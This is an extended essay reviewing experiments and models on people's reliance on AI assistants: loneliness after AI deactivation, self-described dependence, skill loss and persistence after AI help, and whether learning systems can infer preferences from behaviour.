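The evidence so far is about plans and choices, with little on how people see their use of a tool afterwards. Taking the tool away is one way to learn more. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical purposes. They randomly assigned about half to go without AI assistants for two weeks and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and services during the break.

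Over the two weeks, loneliness fell about 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. The two-week group also reported seeing more people in person and having more social support. Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues when they would normally have asked an AI system. The researchers found no significant difference in working time or emotional state.

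Two weeks after the break ended, the two-week group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. Its members also felt more competent and more autonomous (in control of what they did). Neither of these two differences had been significant at the end of the break, so they might be a delayed benefit of having worked without AI. They might also come from participants' pride in having managed two weeks without a tool they use every day, and having earned $80 for it.

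Their later use of AI might show whether the break had changed their minds. The two-week group reported spending less time with AI than the one-day group did. But the ChatGPT records that 326 people shared showed no significant difference between the groups in messages, sessions or time. Use varied so much from person to person that the records could easily fail to show a real reduction. People may also have remembered cutting back more than they had.

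A participant who felt less lonely without ChatGPT might not regret having used it. She could learn that she sees more people without it and still decide that its help is worth the loss. But if she hadn't realised that asking ChatGPT meant asking her friends less often, she had misjudged what she was giving up. This would be miscalibration about company instead of time. The benefit of going without ChatGPT was larger for people with older accounts and did not depend on how much time they spent with AI each day. Perhaps AI changes people's routines gradually, which would make the loss hard to notice.

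The way people joined the experiment limits what it can show. Participants had to agree to give up AI for $40 a week, so anyone who valued it more than that stayed out. People who already wanted a break may have been more willing to take part. A fifth of the participants also dropped out before the final survey of the main study, and more of them were in the one-day group. Among those who finished in the two-week group, 81% followed the rules throughout.

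The experiment also differs from the one with phone limits, where people decided how much to cut back. Zhao and colleagues paid people to stop using AI completely, so their results don't show how much those people would use if they could set their own limits.

### Young adults who call themselves dependent

In the summer of 2025, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues collected written answers from 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week (*Always Want to Use it for Everything*, 2026). Seventy-four of them somewhat or strongly agreed that they were dependent on chatbots.

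One of the 74 participants admitted turning to chatbots too quickly, while knowing that it was probably good to do the work oneself. This is close to the analyst's situation, and if the participant thought so when asking for help, then asking was akrasia. Another wanted to "just get it over with" because the information wouldn't be useful later. That participant seems to have decided that the work wasn't worth doing, and may still think so on reflection.

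A programmer among them said that their coding skills had begun to fade, but also that spending hours on a problem without help achieved little for the time it took. The programmer may or may not have wanted to change. Only a test could show whether the skills had really faded. Others reported better grades, which give a student who wants to pass a reason to continue, even if she is learning less.

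In Frankfurt's terms, then, people who call themselves dependent can be willing users as well as unwilling ones. As a group, the 74 had a more favourable view of AI than the other participants and were keener to use it in their jobs. They also tended to disagree with statements from existing questionnaires about AI dependence. Their median agreement with "I rely too much on AI chatbots" was 2 on a four-point scale.

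Milton and colleagues conclude that these questionnaires, which are largely based on ideas about addiction, miss what dependence on AI is like. Another reading is that many of these people depend on chatbots and don't mind, just as someone can depend on her glasses without wishing she used them less. The written answers support the first reading for some people and the second for others, but they can't show how common each attitude is, because the questionnaire asked directly about dependence and people gave only short answers.

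### Which explanations each design can separate

Only some of these designs can distinguish among the four explanations of the analyst's choice.

| Design | Preference on reflection | Temptation | Miscalibration | Good revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues: preferences and use in separate groups | Can't tell it from temptation | Can't tell it from preference | Measures errors about time and effort | Unlikely, since both groups had the same tasks |
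| Augenblick and colleagues: choices a week ahead and on the day | Doubtful for people who chose commitment | Fits the 9% shift | Controls for forgotten effort, but not for optimism about free time | Surprises should largely cancel out across people |
| Allcott and colleagues: optional phone limits | Doubtful for people who kept using limits | Estimates its share with a model | Can't exclude habits that people failed to foresee | Can't explain a steady wish for limits |
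| Toussaert: rankings of arrangements | Doubtful for people who wanted the story out of reach | Separates resisting from giving in | Compares predictions with behaviour | Does not test it |
| Ek and Samahita: offers to remove videos | Does not test it | Shows some people giving in | Measures errors about one's own weakness | Does not test it |
| Zhao and colleagues: a paid break from AI | Does not test it | Does not test it | Suggests a hidden social cost | Does not test it |
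| Milton and colleagues: written accounts | Fits some accounts | Fits other accounts | Can't check what people believed | Can't check what changed |

Good revision is the hardest explanation to study in a laboratory, because experimenters keep everything the same between the plan and the choice. In ordinary life, deadlines move and children fall ill, so an observer who sees people hand over more work than they planned would have to find out what changed before calling it a lapse.

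A study that separated all four explanations would need to follow the same people throughout. On Sunday, the researchers would ask each person what she planned to do on Thursday, what she would do if the deadline moved or she was exhausted, and how much time she expected the AI system to save. They would record what she did on Thursday, how long it took and what had changed since Sunday. Then they would ask whether she was glad she had done it, first on Friday and again some months later.

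Temptation would be the best explanation if her estimate was accurate, nothing important had changed, and she regretted the choice both times. If she was glad both times, she probably preferred the tool all along, although she might have come to approve of it because she had got used to it. Someone who regretted the choice on Friday but was glad by spring would be harder to classify, because the researchers would first have to decide which verdict to believe.

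## What handing over a task costs later

How seriously to take the analyst's regret next spring depends partly on what she has lost by then from handing over her reports. She has good reason for regret if she can no longer write a report or tell whether the AI system's draft is any good, but little if she writes as well as she otherwise would have and has had her Thursday afternoons free. In several experiments, people learned less when an AI system did the work for them, but most of these experiments tested people within the hour and on skills someone else had chosen.

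### The price of a tool nobody uses

*Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) models a junior researcher who chooses between two projects in each period. A short project yields a payoff of 1 immediately if it succeeds, while a long project yields more, but only in the next period. While her skill is low, she succeeds more often with AI than alone, but she learns only by working alone. After one period of working alone, she can move to high skill, where she always succeeds and has no use for AI.

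Each option's score in a given period is

$$u = r - \alpha(\tau - r)^2 + \delta r'$$

Here *r* is the payoff she can expect now, *r′* is the payoff she can expect next period, and δ is her patience, or how much next period counts relative to this one. The best immediate payoff on offer is τ, so τ − *r* is what she passes up today. The squared term, scaled by α, is the self-control cost, which quadruples when she passes up twice as much.

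Suppose she succeeds with probability 0.4 alone and 0.8 with AI, α is 1, and a successful long project is worth *G* = 1.5 after discounting. The best immediate payoff is then 0.4 without AI and 0.8 with it.

| Option while her skill is low | AI unavailable | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Short project, alone | 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.4² = 0.24 |
| Long project, alone | 0.60 − 0.4² = 0.44 | 0.60 − 0.8² = −0.04 |
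| Short project, with AI | – | 0.80 |
| Long project, with AI | – | 1.20 − 0.8² = 0.56 |

Without AI, she chooses the long project. Once AI is available, both projects score lower if she works alone, because she has a stronger temptation to resist. The short project's score falls by 0.16, while that of the long project, which gives her no reward today, falls by 0.48. If she still works alone, she now picks the short project. Fudenberg and Levine use the term "reversal" for this change in which project she does, which happens even though she never uses AI.

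Her patience determines whether she works alone. Once she has high skill, the short project pays 1 for certain and the long one scores only 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so she gets 1 in every later period. Fudenberg and Levine compare whole futures by averaging her scores over time, with a weight of 1 − δ on the current period and δ on everything after it. With *G* fixed at 1.5, the averages are:

| Patience | No AI | AI available, she works alone | AI available, she uses it |
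|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.9 | 0.944 | 0.924 | 0.80 |
| δ = 0.7 | 0.832 | 0.772 | 0.80 |
| δ = 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

At δ = 0.9 she works alone, but her average still falls from 0.944 to 0.924. She becomes as skilled as she would have without AI, so the whole loss comes in the first period, when she has to resist using it.

At δ = 0.5 she uses AI, which raises her payoff from 0.72 to 0.80. But later she gets 0.8 in every period instead of the 1 she would have got if she had learned to do the work. She may wish she had learned last year and still not start this year, because she faces the same comparison now as she did then.

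At δ = 0.7 she uses AI, although she would be better off if it had never existed. Working alone would now score only 0.772, so using AI is her best remaining choice. She is like the analyst who wants the AI system switched off while still using it.

### Three more effects

Fudenberg and Levine name three other effects. One is discouragement, in which the researcher gives up a long project she would have done alone and has AI do a short one instead. This happens at δ = 0.7 and δ = 0.5.

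In blowing off, she keeps the long project but has AI do it. If α is 0.5 instead of 1, the long project with AI scores 1.2 − 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.88, compared with 0.80 for the short one, and at δ = 0.5 she hands it over. She is as ambitious as before but has stopped learning from the work. Of the four effects, this is closest to the analyst's case, since the analyst still wants a good report.

The last effect, encouragement, goes the other way. Suppose *G* and α are both 5. Without AI, the long project scores 0.4 × 5 − 5 × 0.16 = 1.2 while her skill is low. High skill would bring only 1 a period, because being able to get 1 today would make the long project too hard to stick to, so she stays unskilled. Once AI is available, the best she can do with low skill is 0.8 a period. Learning brings −0.4 in the first period and 1 in each later one, which averages 0.86 at δ = 0.9, so she learns. AI makes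 her more skilled but leaves her worse off, with an average of 0.86 instead of 1.2, so a gain in skill doesn't always mean that a tool has helped someone.

### Why the cost has to be squared

The reversal depends on squaring the self-control cost. Suppose the cost is instead α(τ − *r*), with α at 0.4, so that the two projects again score 0.40 and 0.44 without AI. When AI raises τ from 0.4 to 0.8, both scores fall by 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, to 0.24 and 0.28, and the long project still scores higher. With a linear cost, a new temptation adds the same amount to the self-control cost of every other option, so their order stays the same. Gul and Pesendorfer's self-control cost is linear in this way, so in their model an unused AI system can't change how the analyst ranks her other options.

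The present-bias formula includes no penalty for turning down an option, so an AI system that the analyst doesn't use, and doesn't expect to use later, changes neither her choice nor her welfare. A present-biased person changes her mind when it is time to make the effort, whereas Fudenberg and Levine's researcher can change hers when the tool becomes available, even though the effort is no closer than before.

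The remedies differ too. A fine payable next month can keep a present-biased person to her plan. In Fudenberg and Levine's model, such a fine could stop the researcher from using AI, but the immediate payoff would be just as tempting, so she would do better to have the system switched off.

Nobody has shown that the cost of resisting AI grows in the way reversal requires. Toussaert's participants wanted a story put out of reach even though they expected to resist it, which is consistent with either a linear or a squared cost. An experimenter could test for reversal by letting people choose between two tasks to do by hand, with an AI system visible on some days and absent on others.

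### When losing a skill is no loss

If α is 0, adding AI can't lower the researcher's average, because she uses it only if she gains at least as much as the skill was worth to her. So losing a skill isn't necessarily a mistake, even by the person's own standards.

The basic model also assumes that using AI teaches her nothing. Fudenberg and Levine relax this assumption in a more general version. In one of their examples, working alone always leads to high skill, and working with AI does so 99% of the time. If AI also raises her chance of success from 10% to 90%, she uses it however patient she is. In another example, skill fades so quickly that she would often have to relearn it, so AI can be the better choice even if she is very patient.

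The most important assumption is that a skilled person does better than AI. If AI succeeded every time, the researcher could get 1 in every period from the start by using it, the same as she would get with high skill. Her later self would have no reason to object unless she valued the skill for its own sake, which the model leaves out.

### Giving up sooner once the help is gone

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials with 1,222 Americans. In each, some people solved a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and others worked without it. GPT-5 already had each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the answer. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning, and both groups did the same three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, but a wrong guess carried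 no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat a skip as a sign of giving up.

| Last three problems | Solved after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but anyone with AI could pass that test by copying. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, which left more weak solvers in the AI group. In the second trial, they screened people on problems that everyone did alone. The gap in problems solved fell from 17 points to 6, and the gap in skipping was no longer statistically significant. For reading, both gaps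 were significant.

How people used the AI system seems to matter. In the second trial, 61% of those who had it said they mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the last three problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who mainly asked for hints or clarifications solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as people who never had AI.

But people chose whether to ask for answers or hints, so differences between the people who made each choice probably explain part of the gap. The 37 people who had the AI system and said they didn't use it solved 89%, well above the 77% in the group without AI, although both groups had worked unaided. People who turn down help may be better at fractions or more determined. The groups had done about equally well beforehand, but on only three easy problems.

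The fraction trials are also better evidence of missed practice than of damage to an existing skill, because one of the three final problems repeated an earlier problem exactly. People without AI had already tried to solve it, while someone with AI might only have copied the answer.

Skipping is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues suggest that once AI has finished tasks in seconds, working alone feels slower and harder than before. They also think people who get answers at once have fewer chances to find out what they can do. On either account, handing over one task makes it more tempting to hand over the next, which fits Yu and colleagues' finding that people who started with a chatbot went on to use it more. But people who skipped may simply have been annoyed at losing a tool that did everything. They were also getting a flat fee, so trying harder would not have earned them more.

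### Six ways to use an assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied working adults who had to learn while getting a job done, a situation closer to the analyst's. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz without AI.

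The programmers who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others averaged 67%, according to *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. The largest gap in scores was on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which presumably gave them useful practice.

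Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI group by how they worked.

| What they did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
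| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and the programmers again chose for themselves how to use the AI system. Still, the table suggests that the analyst need not choose between learning and a free afternoon. The seven who asked only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than the four who handed everything over, but scored 26 points higher. The four who kept sending errors back to the AI system took longer and scored lower than either of these groups.

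In the first pilot study for this experiment, 35% of the people whom Shen and Tamkin had told not to use AI used it anyway. In the next pilot they gave stricter warnings, and about 25% still did. These people were on a crowdwork site and may never have wanted to learn Trio, so using AI may not have gone against their own judgement. Still, someone who writes "no AI on Thursdays" in her calendar probably can't rely on the rule alone to stop her from using it.

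### Hints in place of answers

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a trial that compared giving students answers with giving them hints. Nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey took part. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the students practised, and then they took a closed-book exam on very similar problems. The practice and the exam both counted towards their grades.

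During practice, some classes had only their books and notes. Others had GPT Base, an ordinary chat window running GPT-4. A third set had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with extra instructions from teachers. These included the correct solution, common mistakes, and a direction to give hints rather than the answer.

Students with only books averaged 28% on the practice problems, compared with about 42% for those using GPT Base and about 65% for those using GPT Tutor. On the exam, the book group averaged 32% and the GPT Base group about 27%, which is roughly one sixth lower. The GPT Tutor group did about as well on the exam as the book group, even though it had scored more than twice as high in practice.

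GPT Base was also often wrong. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that it correctly answered the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", only 51% of the time. But the researchers conclude that students did worse mainly because they relied on the answers instead of working through the problems. Better models would make fewer errors but would not remove this harm. If GPT Base's errors had misled students, they should have done worst on exam problems that resembled the practice problems it got wrong. The researchers found no clear sign of this for errors of logic, which made up most of the total.

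The students with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they had. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, by contrast, programmers without AI correctly reported learning more. People can sometimes tell how much they have learned, but not reliably, so asking the analyst on Friday or in the spring may not settle the dispute. She may be sincerely glad that the machine wrote her reports because she hasn't found out what she can no longer do. She would then be misjudging her own skill, which is a separate error from the misjudged time savings that Yu and colleagues measured.

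### A trial in which AI helped

Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite overall effect in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. About half could use any AI tool they liked, and 68% of those did. On a test without AI straight afterwards, the group with access scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the group without, which scored 56.3%. A week later, the group with access was still 5.1 points ahead. Some students with access broke the rules on the first test, but Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains at most a modest share of the gain.

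The task probably explains much of the difference from the other trials. Students with AI spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching. AI did some of the writing, which left them more time for the facts and concepts on the test. In the fraction trials, AI could solve the same kind of problems that people then had to solve alone.

When everyone wrote another essay unaided a week later, the group that had used AI wrote more clearly and kept closer to the question. But undergraduates who have written dozens of essays lose little practice by missing part of one, while an analyst who skips a whole winter of reports loses far more.

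As in the other studies, what people handed over mattered. Students who mostly asked AI to explain things kept their gains on the test a week later, and their unaided essays tended to be better. Those who mostly had it write for them produced better essays on the day, but that advantage was gone a week later.

### Taking the answer as given

Handing over a task can also lead to a wrong answer that nobody checks. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides both intuition and deliberate thought. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the test-taker has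 to work out the price of the ball. Most people think of ten cents, but the correct answer is five.

In one study, people could consult an AI assistant while answering questions, and the researchers controlled whether it was right. According to *The AI Mind Trick*, a newsletter article about the study, people used the assistant on more than half of the questions. Their accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points when it was right and fell about 15 points below the baseline when it was wrong.

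On those figures, the assistant raises a person's overall accuracy if it is right more than about 38% of the time, because the gains and losses balance at 37.5% (0.375 × 25 = 0.625 × 15). Trusting it without checking may then be a sensible habit for someone who has a good assistant and only wants correct answers, but it is a bad one for someone whose job is to catch the remaining errors.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect in which people who got AI advice were less willing to admit that they didn't know, even when the researchers paid them for accuracy. But the AI system was almost always wrong on the questions in the study, and nobody has tested whether the effect is as strong when the system is usually right.

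Both experiments measured mistakes that people made during the task, so they don't show that people became worse at thinking afterwards. If the analyst accepts a bad figure in Thursday's draft, her client may suffer for it next month. She could still check the next draft properly, whereas regaining a lost skill takes longer.

### An hour, a week and several years

There is less evidence that the loss lasts. Liu and colleagues tested people a few minutes after they lost access to AI, and say that the effect may have faded hours or days later. Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz right after the task. Bastani and colleagues worked with the same students over a semester, but gave each exam at the end of the practice session. Contractor and Reyes waited a week and found a benefit. Liu and colleagues also cite a trial by Barcaui, published in 2025, in which undergraduates did worse after coursework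 with AI, and the effect lasted.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) covers a much longer period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Because two users can submit the same AI-assisted code when only one has learned from writing it, Yao linked the users to the entry lists of two international contests that ban AI and enforce the ban in person. The patterns he found are consistent with qualifying rounds admitting people who use AI alongside practice and excluding those who use it in place of practice. But the study is observational, and people who have AI solve their practice problems may have cared less about improving to begin with.

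Most of these studies also concern skills that people were still acquiring. The evidence that people lose skills they already have is weaker still. Contractor and Reyes mention an observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies, whose results fit a loss of skill after routine work with AI, but they also mention customer-support agents who learned from their AI system. People can often make up a missed lesson, too. In Fudenberg and Levine's basic model, the researcher can become highly skilled after any single period of working alone, so she never loses the chance. If the analyst could recover her writing in a month of practice, she has lost a month at most by choosing convenience for a winter. If it would take years, or if she has been promoted to a job where nobody lets her practise, her later self has much more to object to.

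### Skills people keep and skills they drop

In all of these trials, researchers or teachers chose what people would learn, so a lower score doesn't show that anyone lost a skill they wanted. Most adults in Liu and colleagues' trials had probably not planned to get better at fractions. Liu and colleagues reply that children need fractions before they can learn algebra, which is a good reason to worry about schools but a poor one to worry about adults who have calculators.

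*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) contrasts generative AI with calculators, spreadsheets and search engines, which it says made people faster without a comparable decline in what they remembered. Its explanation is similar to the Cosmos Institute's argument that a chatbot can also take over the thinking. The difference depends partly on how people use the tool. A bookkeeper who has software add up her columns still decides what belongs in them, and she could use a chatbot just to do the addition too.

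Some skills are worth keeping because people need them to supervise automated systems or take over when they fail. Shen and Tamkin's quiz tested whether people could read code, find errors in it and understand the ideas behind it, because someone who supervises an AI system needs these skills. They left out questions about writing code, since a programmer can correct a syntax error with a quick search. Bastani and colleagues cite American regulators' advice that pilots use autopilot less so that they could still fly when it failed. As AI systems get better, fewer people may need such skills, but those who do will get less practice in their ordinary work.

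Other skills matter to people whether or not a machine is better at them. The student who hopes to find out what people love in Livy gains little from a perfect translation. What the analyst loses depends on why she wanted to write. If she wanted to learn to notice when a draft is wrong, she might keep most of that benefit by questioning the AI system about its draft, as Shen and Tamkin's best scorers did with their code. If she wanted to be able to write a report herself, she has to write some. The consultant is happy to hand over his reports. He may write worse in five years without losing anything he cares about, provided he can still tell a good report from a bad one.

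## What a learning system can infer from choices and ratings

The consultant and the analyst type the same request on Thursday, but only the consultant would be glad, on reflection, if an assistant started drafting the next report unasked. Researchers have looked for ways to tell such people apart and have proved that some obvious methods can't work.

### Four analysts with the same record

Four hypothetical analysts all hand over Thursday's report, each for a different one of the four reasons. Writing it takes *e* more effort than handing it over and brings a later benefit *b*. As before, writing scores β*b* − *e* on Thursday and β(*b* − *e*) on Sunday, and handing over scores 0.

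| Why she hands over | β | *b* | *e* | Score on Sunday | Score on Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers the tool | 1 | 4 | 5 | −1 | −1 |
| Temptation | 0.6 | 8 | 5 | +1.8 | −0.2 |
| Miscalibration | 1 | 8 | 5, but she believes 9 | −1 | −1 |
| Good reason to revise | 1 | 8 | 5 expected, 9 on the day | +3 | −1 |

All four scores are below zero on Thursday, so the assistant receives four identical requests. The miscalibrated analyst believes the tool saves her 9 units of effort when it saves 5. On Sunday, the analyst with a good reason to revise expected the work to take her the usual 5 units, but by Thursday the deadline has moved and it would take her 9.

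Other evidence can separate them.

| Why she hands over | Plan on Sunday | Thursday's choice if she knows the true effort | Pays for a commitment device | Verdict on Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers the tool | Hand over | Hand over | No | Glad |
| Temptation | Write | Hand over | Yes, if she foresees it | Wishes she had written |
| Miscalibration | Hand over | Write | No | Glad, until she learns her mistake |
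| Good reason to revise | Write | Hand over | No | Glad |

Suppose the assistant asks the analysts on Sunday whether they will write the report or hand it over. Those who say they will hand it over either prefer the tool or are miscalibrated. Telling them the true effort distinguishes the two, because the miscalibrated analyst then scores writing at +3. Those who say they will write it are facing either temptation or a surprise. By Friday the effort is no longer immediate, so the tempted analyst compares 8 with 5 and regrets her choice, while the analyst whose deadline moved compares 8 with 9 and does not regret hers. A request for a commitment device is weaker evidence, because the commitment experiments found that some people ask for protection they don't need.

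However long the assistant watches what people choose on Thursdays, it can't learn everything it could learn by asking them. Suppose the reports vary in effort, and the assistant knows the exact level of effort above which the tempted analyst hands a report over. She writes it when *e* is below 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 and hands it over when *e* is above 4.8. A second analyst with no present bias and a later benefit of 4.8 would make the same choice every Thursday. The assistant can infer only β times *b* from their choices, and this is 4.8 for both. But if a report takes an effort of 5, the tempted analyst plans on Sunday to write it, while the second analyst plans to hand it over.

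### Working backwards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the main technique for learning what people want from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores outcomes, and the system finds behaviour that scores well. The inverse method starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. According to the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell, who set out the problem in 2000, hoped to model how humans and animals learn and to give machines a reward function to act on. Engineers now use the method to guide self-driving cars in places the cars haven't driven before.

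If the aim is to find out what someone wants, it matters a great deal whether the inferred reward function matches what that person cares about, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. It doesn't much matter for a car that only has to imitate a good human driver.

Most versions of the method assume that people choose what is best for them, apart from random slips. A common formula makes the chance of each choice proportional to exp(α × score), where a higher α means fewer slips. If writing scored 3 higher than handing over to the analyst, and α were 1, she would hand over by mistake about 5% of the time. Ten handovers in a row would then be almost impossible, so the system concludes that she prefers handing over. But temptation can push her the same way every week, unlike a random slip.

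Evans and colleagues wrote a program that accounts for temptation and false beliefs as well as preferences. In their examples, people walk through a small grid of streets to a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop or one of two branches of a donut store. Alice sets off on the shortest route to the cafe but goes into a donut store on the way. Beth has similar tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the store.

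The program calculates how likely each walk would be under many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discounting and random error. It infers from Alice's walk that she either behaves very erratically or is naive about temptation. If she is naive, she must prefer the cafe to the donuts, because she set off for it, but not by enough to walk past them. Beth's detour is harder to interpret. If the noodle shop was closed and she didn't know, she may have been going there for noodles.

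In another example, someone goes to the donut store twice and the cafe once. A program that ignores temptation infers that she prefers donuts and treats the trip to the cafe as an error. Evans and colleagues' program gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe. That is only slightly above 0.5, and it depends on how common the program assumes random errors are.

Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain walks like Alice's and Beth's, and temptation got the highest ratings. But these people had already seen two walks that suggested a preference for the cafe, which made temptation an easier guess.

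The method works as well as it does because a person's route shows what she planned to do. Alice's first steps towards the cafe are like the analyst's decision on Sunday, but a request in a chat window doesn't show what the analyst had decided earlier. An assistant that could see her files might find two paragraphs she had written before giving up. These would suggest that she had meant to write the report herself, but they wouldn't show whether she stopped because of temptation or because the client phoned.

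### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

Evans and colleagues told their program which kinds of error to look for. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) asked what a system could learn without being told. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which contains everything she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into actions and contains all her biases. Together these produce her policy π, meaning what she does in every situation:

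$$p(R) = \pi$$

Suppose the system knows the analyst's behaviour, π, perfectly, so further observation can't help it. It still has to infer her planner, *p*, and her reward function, *R*. Any *R* will fit, because some planner would always turn it into the same behaviour. If the analyst hands over her reports, she may love handing them over and plan well, or hate it and plan terribly. A system with no assumptions about her planning therefore risks serious harm whatever it does. For any course of action, the system can't rule out some reward function under which that course loses at least half as much as the worst possible course could lose.

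Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. They then construct three absurd pairs:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces her actual behaviour whatever she wants.
- She wants to do exactly what she does in each situation, and her planner picks the most rewarding action.
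- She wants to avoid exactly what she does, and her planner picks the least rewarding action.

Each absurd pair takes only a few lines of code beyond a description of her behaviour. Every other pair has to reproduce the same behaviour, so none can be much shorter. The absurd pairs are therefore among the simplest explanations.

The correct account of her wants and planning also has this problem. If we put a minus sign in front of both, the signs cancel and the predicted behaviour stays the same, while the program describing her is hardly any longer. A preference for simplicity therefore isn't enough to determine whether a system should give her what she wants or the exact opposite.

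These results hold for any reasonable programming language, though someone could invent a language in which the right pair is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, without proving it, that sensible explanations of human behaviour are more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that a sensible pair has to specify the size of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people's ideas of rationality vary. Some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after discussing gambles like Savage's with researchers.

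### What the proof leaves open

One objection is that this argument against relying on simplicity would also apply to physics. A physicist could describe the universe as an empty void plus a law that lists everything that ever happens, and that absurd theory might seem as simple as any other. Yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding laws of nature. The shortest program for human behaviour may consist of sensible wants and ordinary biases, just as the shortest description of events may consist of the true laws and starting conditions.

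This is a fair reply to the conjecture, since a sensible explanation could be very complex and still be the simplest one, but it doesn't solve the problem of the minus signs. Physicists lose little if two descriptions predict the same events, but an assistant acts on only one half of its description, the reward function *R*. If it gets the sign of *R* wrong, it can predict everything the analyst does and still work against her. Her brain may also have no separate reward function for the shortest program to describe.

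A more practical reply is that people routinely work out what others want and often agree. People who see the analyst eating lunch assume she wants to eat, not that she is trying to starve and failing. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and infer that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong, and that these assumptions aren't learned from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and suggest building a few of them into learning systems.

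A few such assumptions would rule out the absurd pairs, but all four explanations of Thursday are sensible. A designer needs a further assumption to choose between them, such as "what people say they want when they are calm is usually what they want". Frankfurt or Watson might accept something like it, but Infante and colleagues would ask why Sunday's answer should count for more. Asking the analyst doesn't avoid the problem, because her answer on Sunday is also behaviour, and a system has to assume that she means it.

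### Waiting until the deadline

Suppose the designers assume, as economists often do, that people choose sensibly apart from a possible present bias. Someone who leaves a task until the last moment may be present-biased, or she may have been waiting for an easier day, as Heidhues and Strack (2021) point out in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*. They consider cases where how burdensome a task is varies from day to day and only the person herself can observe it. Any record in which she becomes more likely to finish as the deadline approaches is then consistent with every value of the present-bias parameter β, whether she is fully naive or fully sophisticated about her bias.

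In one of their examples, two people have thirty days to pay a parking fine. One has no present bias and the other has a β of 0.8, but their costs also vary in slightly different ways. Their chances of paying on any given day differ by less than 0.5%.

Economists often get round this by assuming that costs follow a particular distribution, such as a bell curve. Heidhues and Strack imagine an economist who studies a person with no present bias (β = 1) and knows her exact behaviour and the true average and spread of her payoffs. If he assumes a bell curve, he estimates her β at about 0.82. If he assumes the extreme value distribution, another common choice, he estimates it at about 0.56 and concludes that she has severe present bias.

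It helps to know what she would pay each day to be rid of the task, for instance by having someone else file her taxes at once. In this example, five days of such answers gave almost no information about β. Twenty days were enough to estimate it precisely, provided the economist already knew her ordinary impatience.

Skalse and Abate prove a related result about people who discount hyperbolically, as Ainslie describes. In their example, buying a gym membership has a value of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the results 30. These happen one step apart, and the person divides each value by 1 plus the number of steps until it arrives. At home, she values the whole plan at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so she buys the membership. At the gym, she values exercising at −16 + 15 = −1, so she goes home. Skalse and Abate show that watching people like her generally doesn't reveal enough about their preferences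 for any algorithm to identify the best course of action for them, however much data it has.

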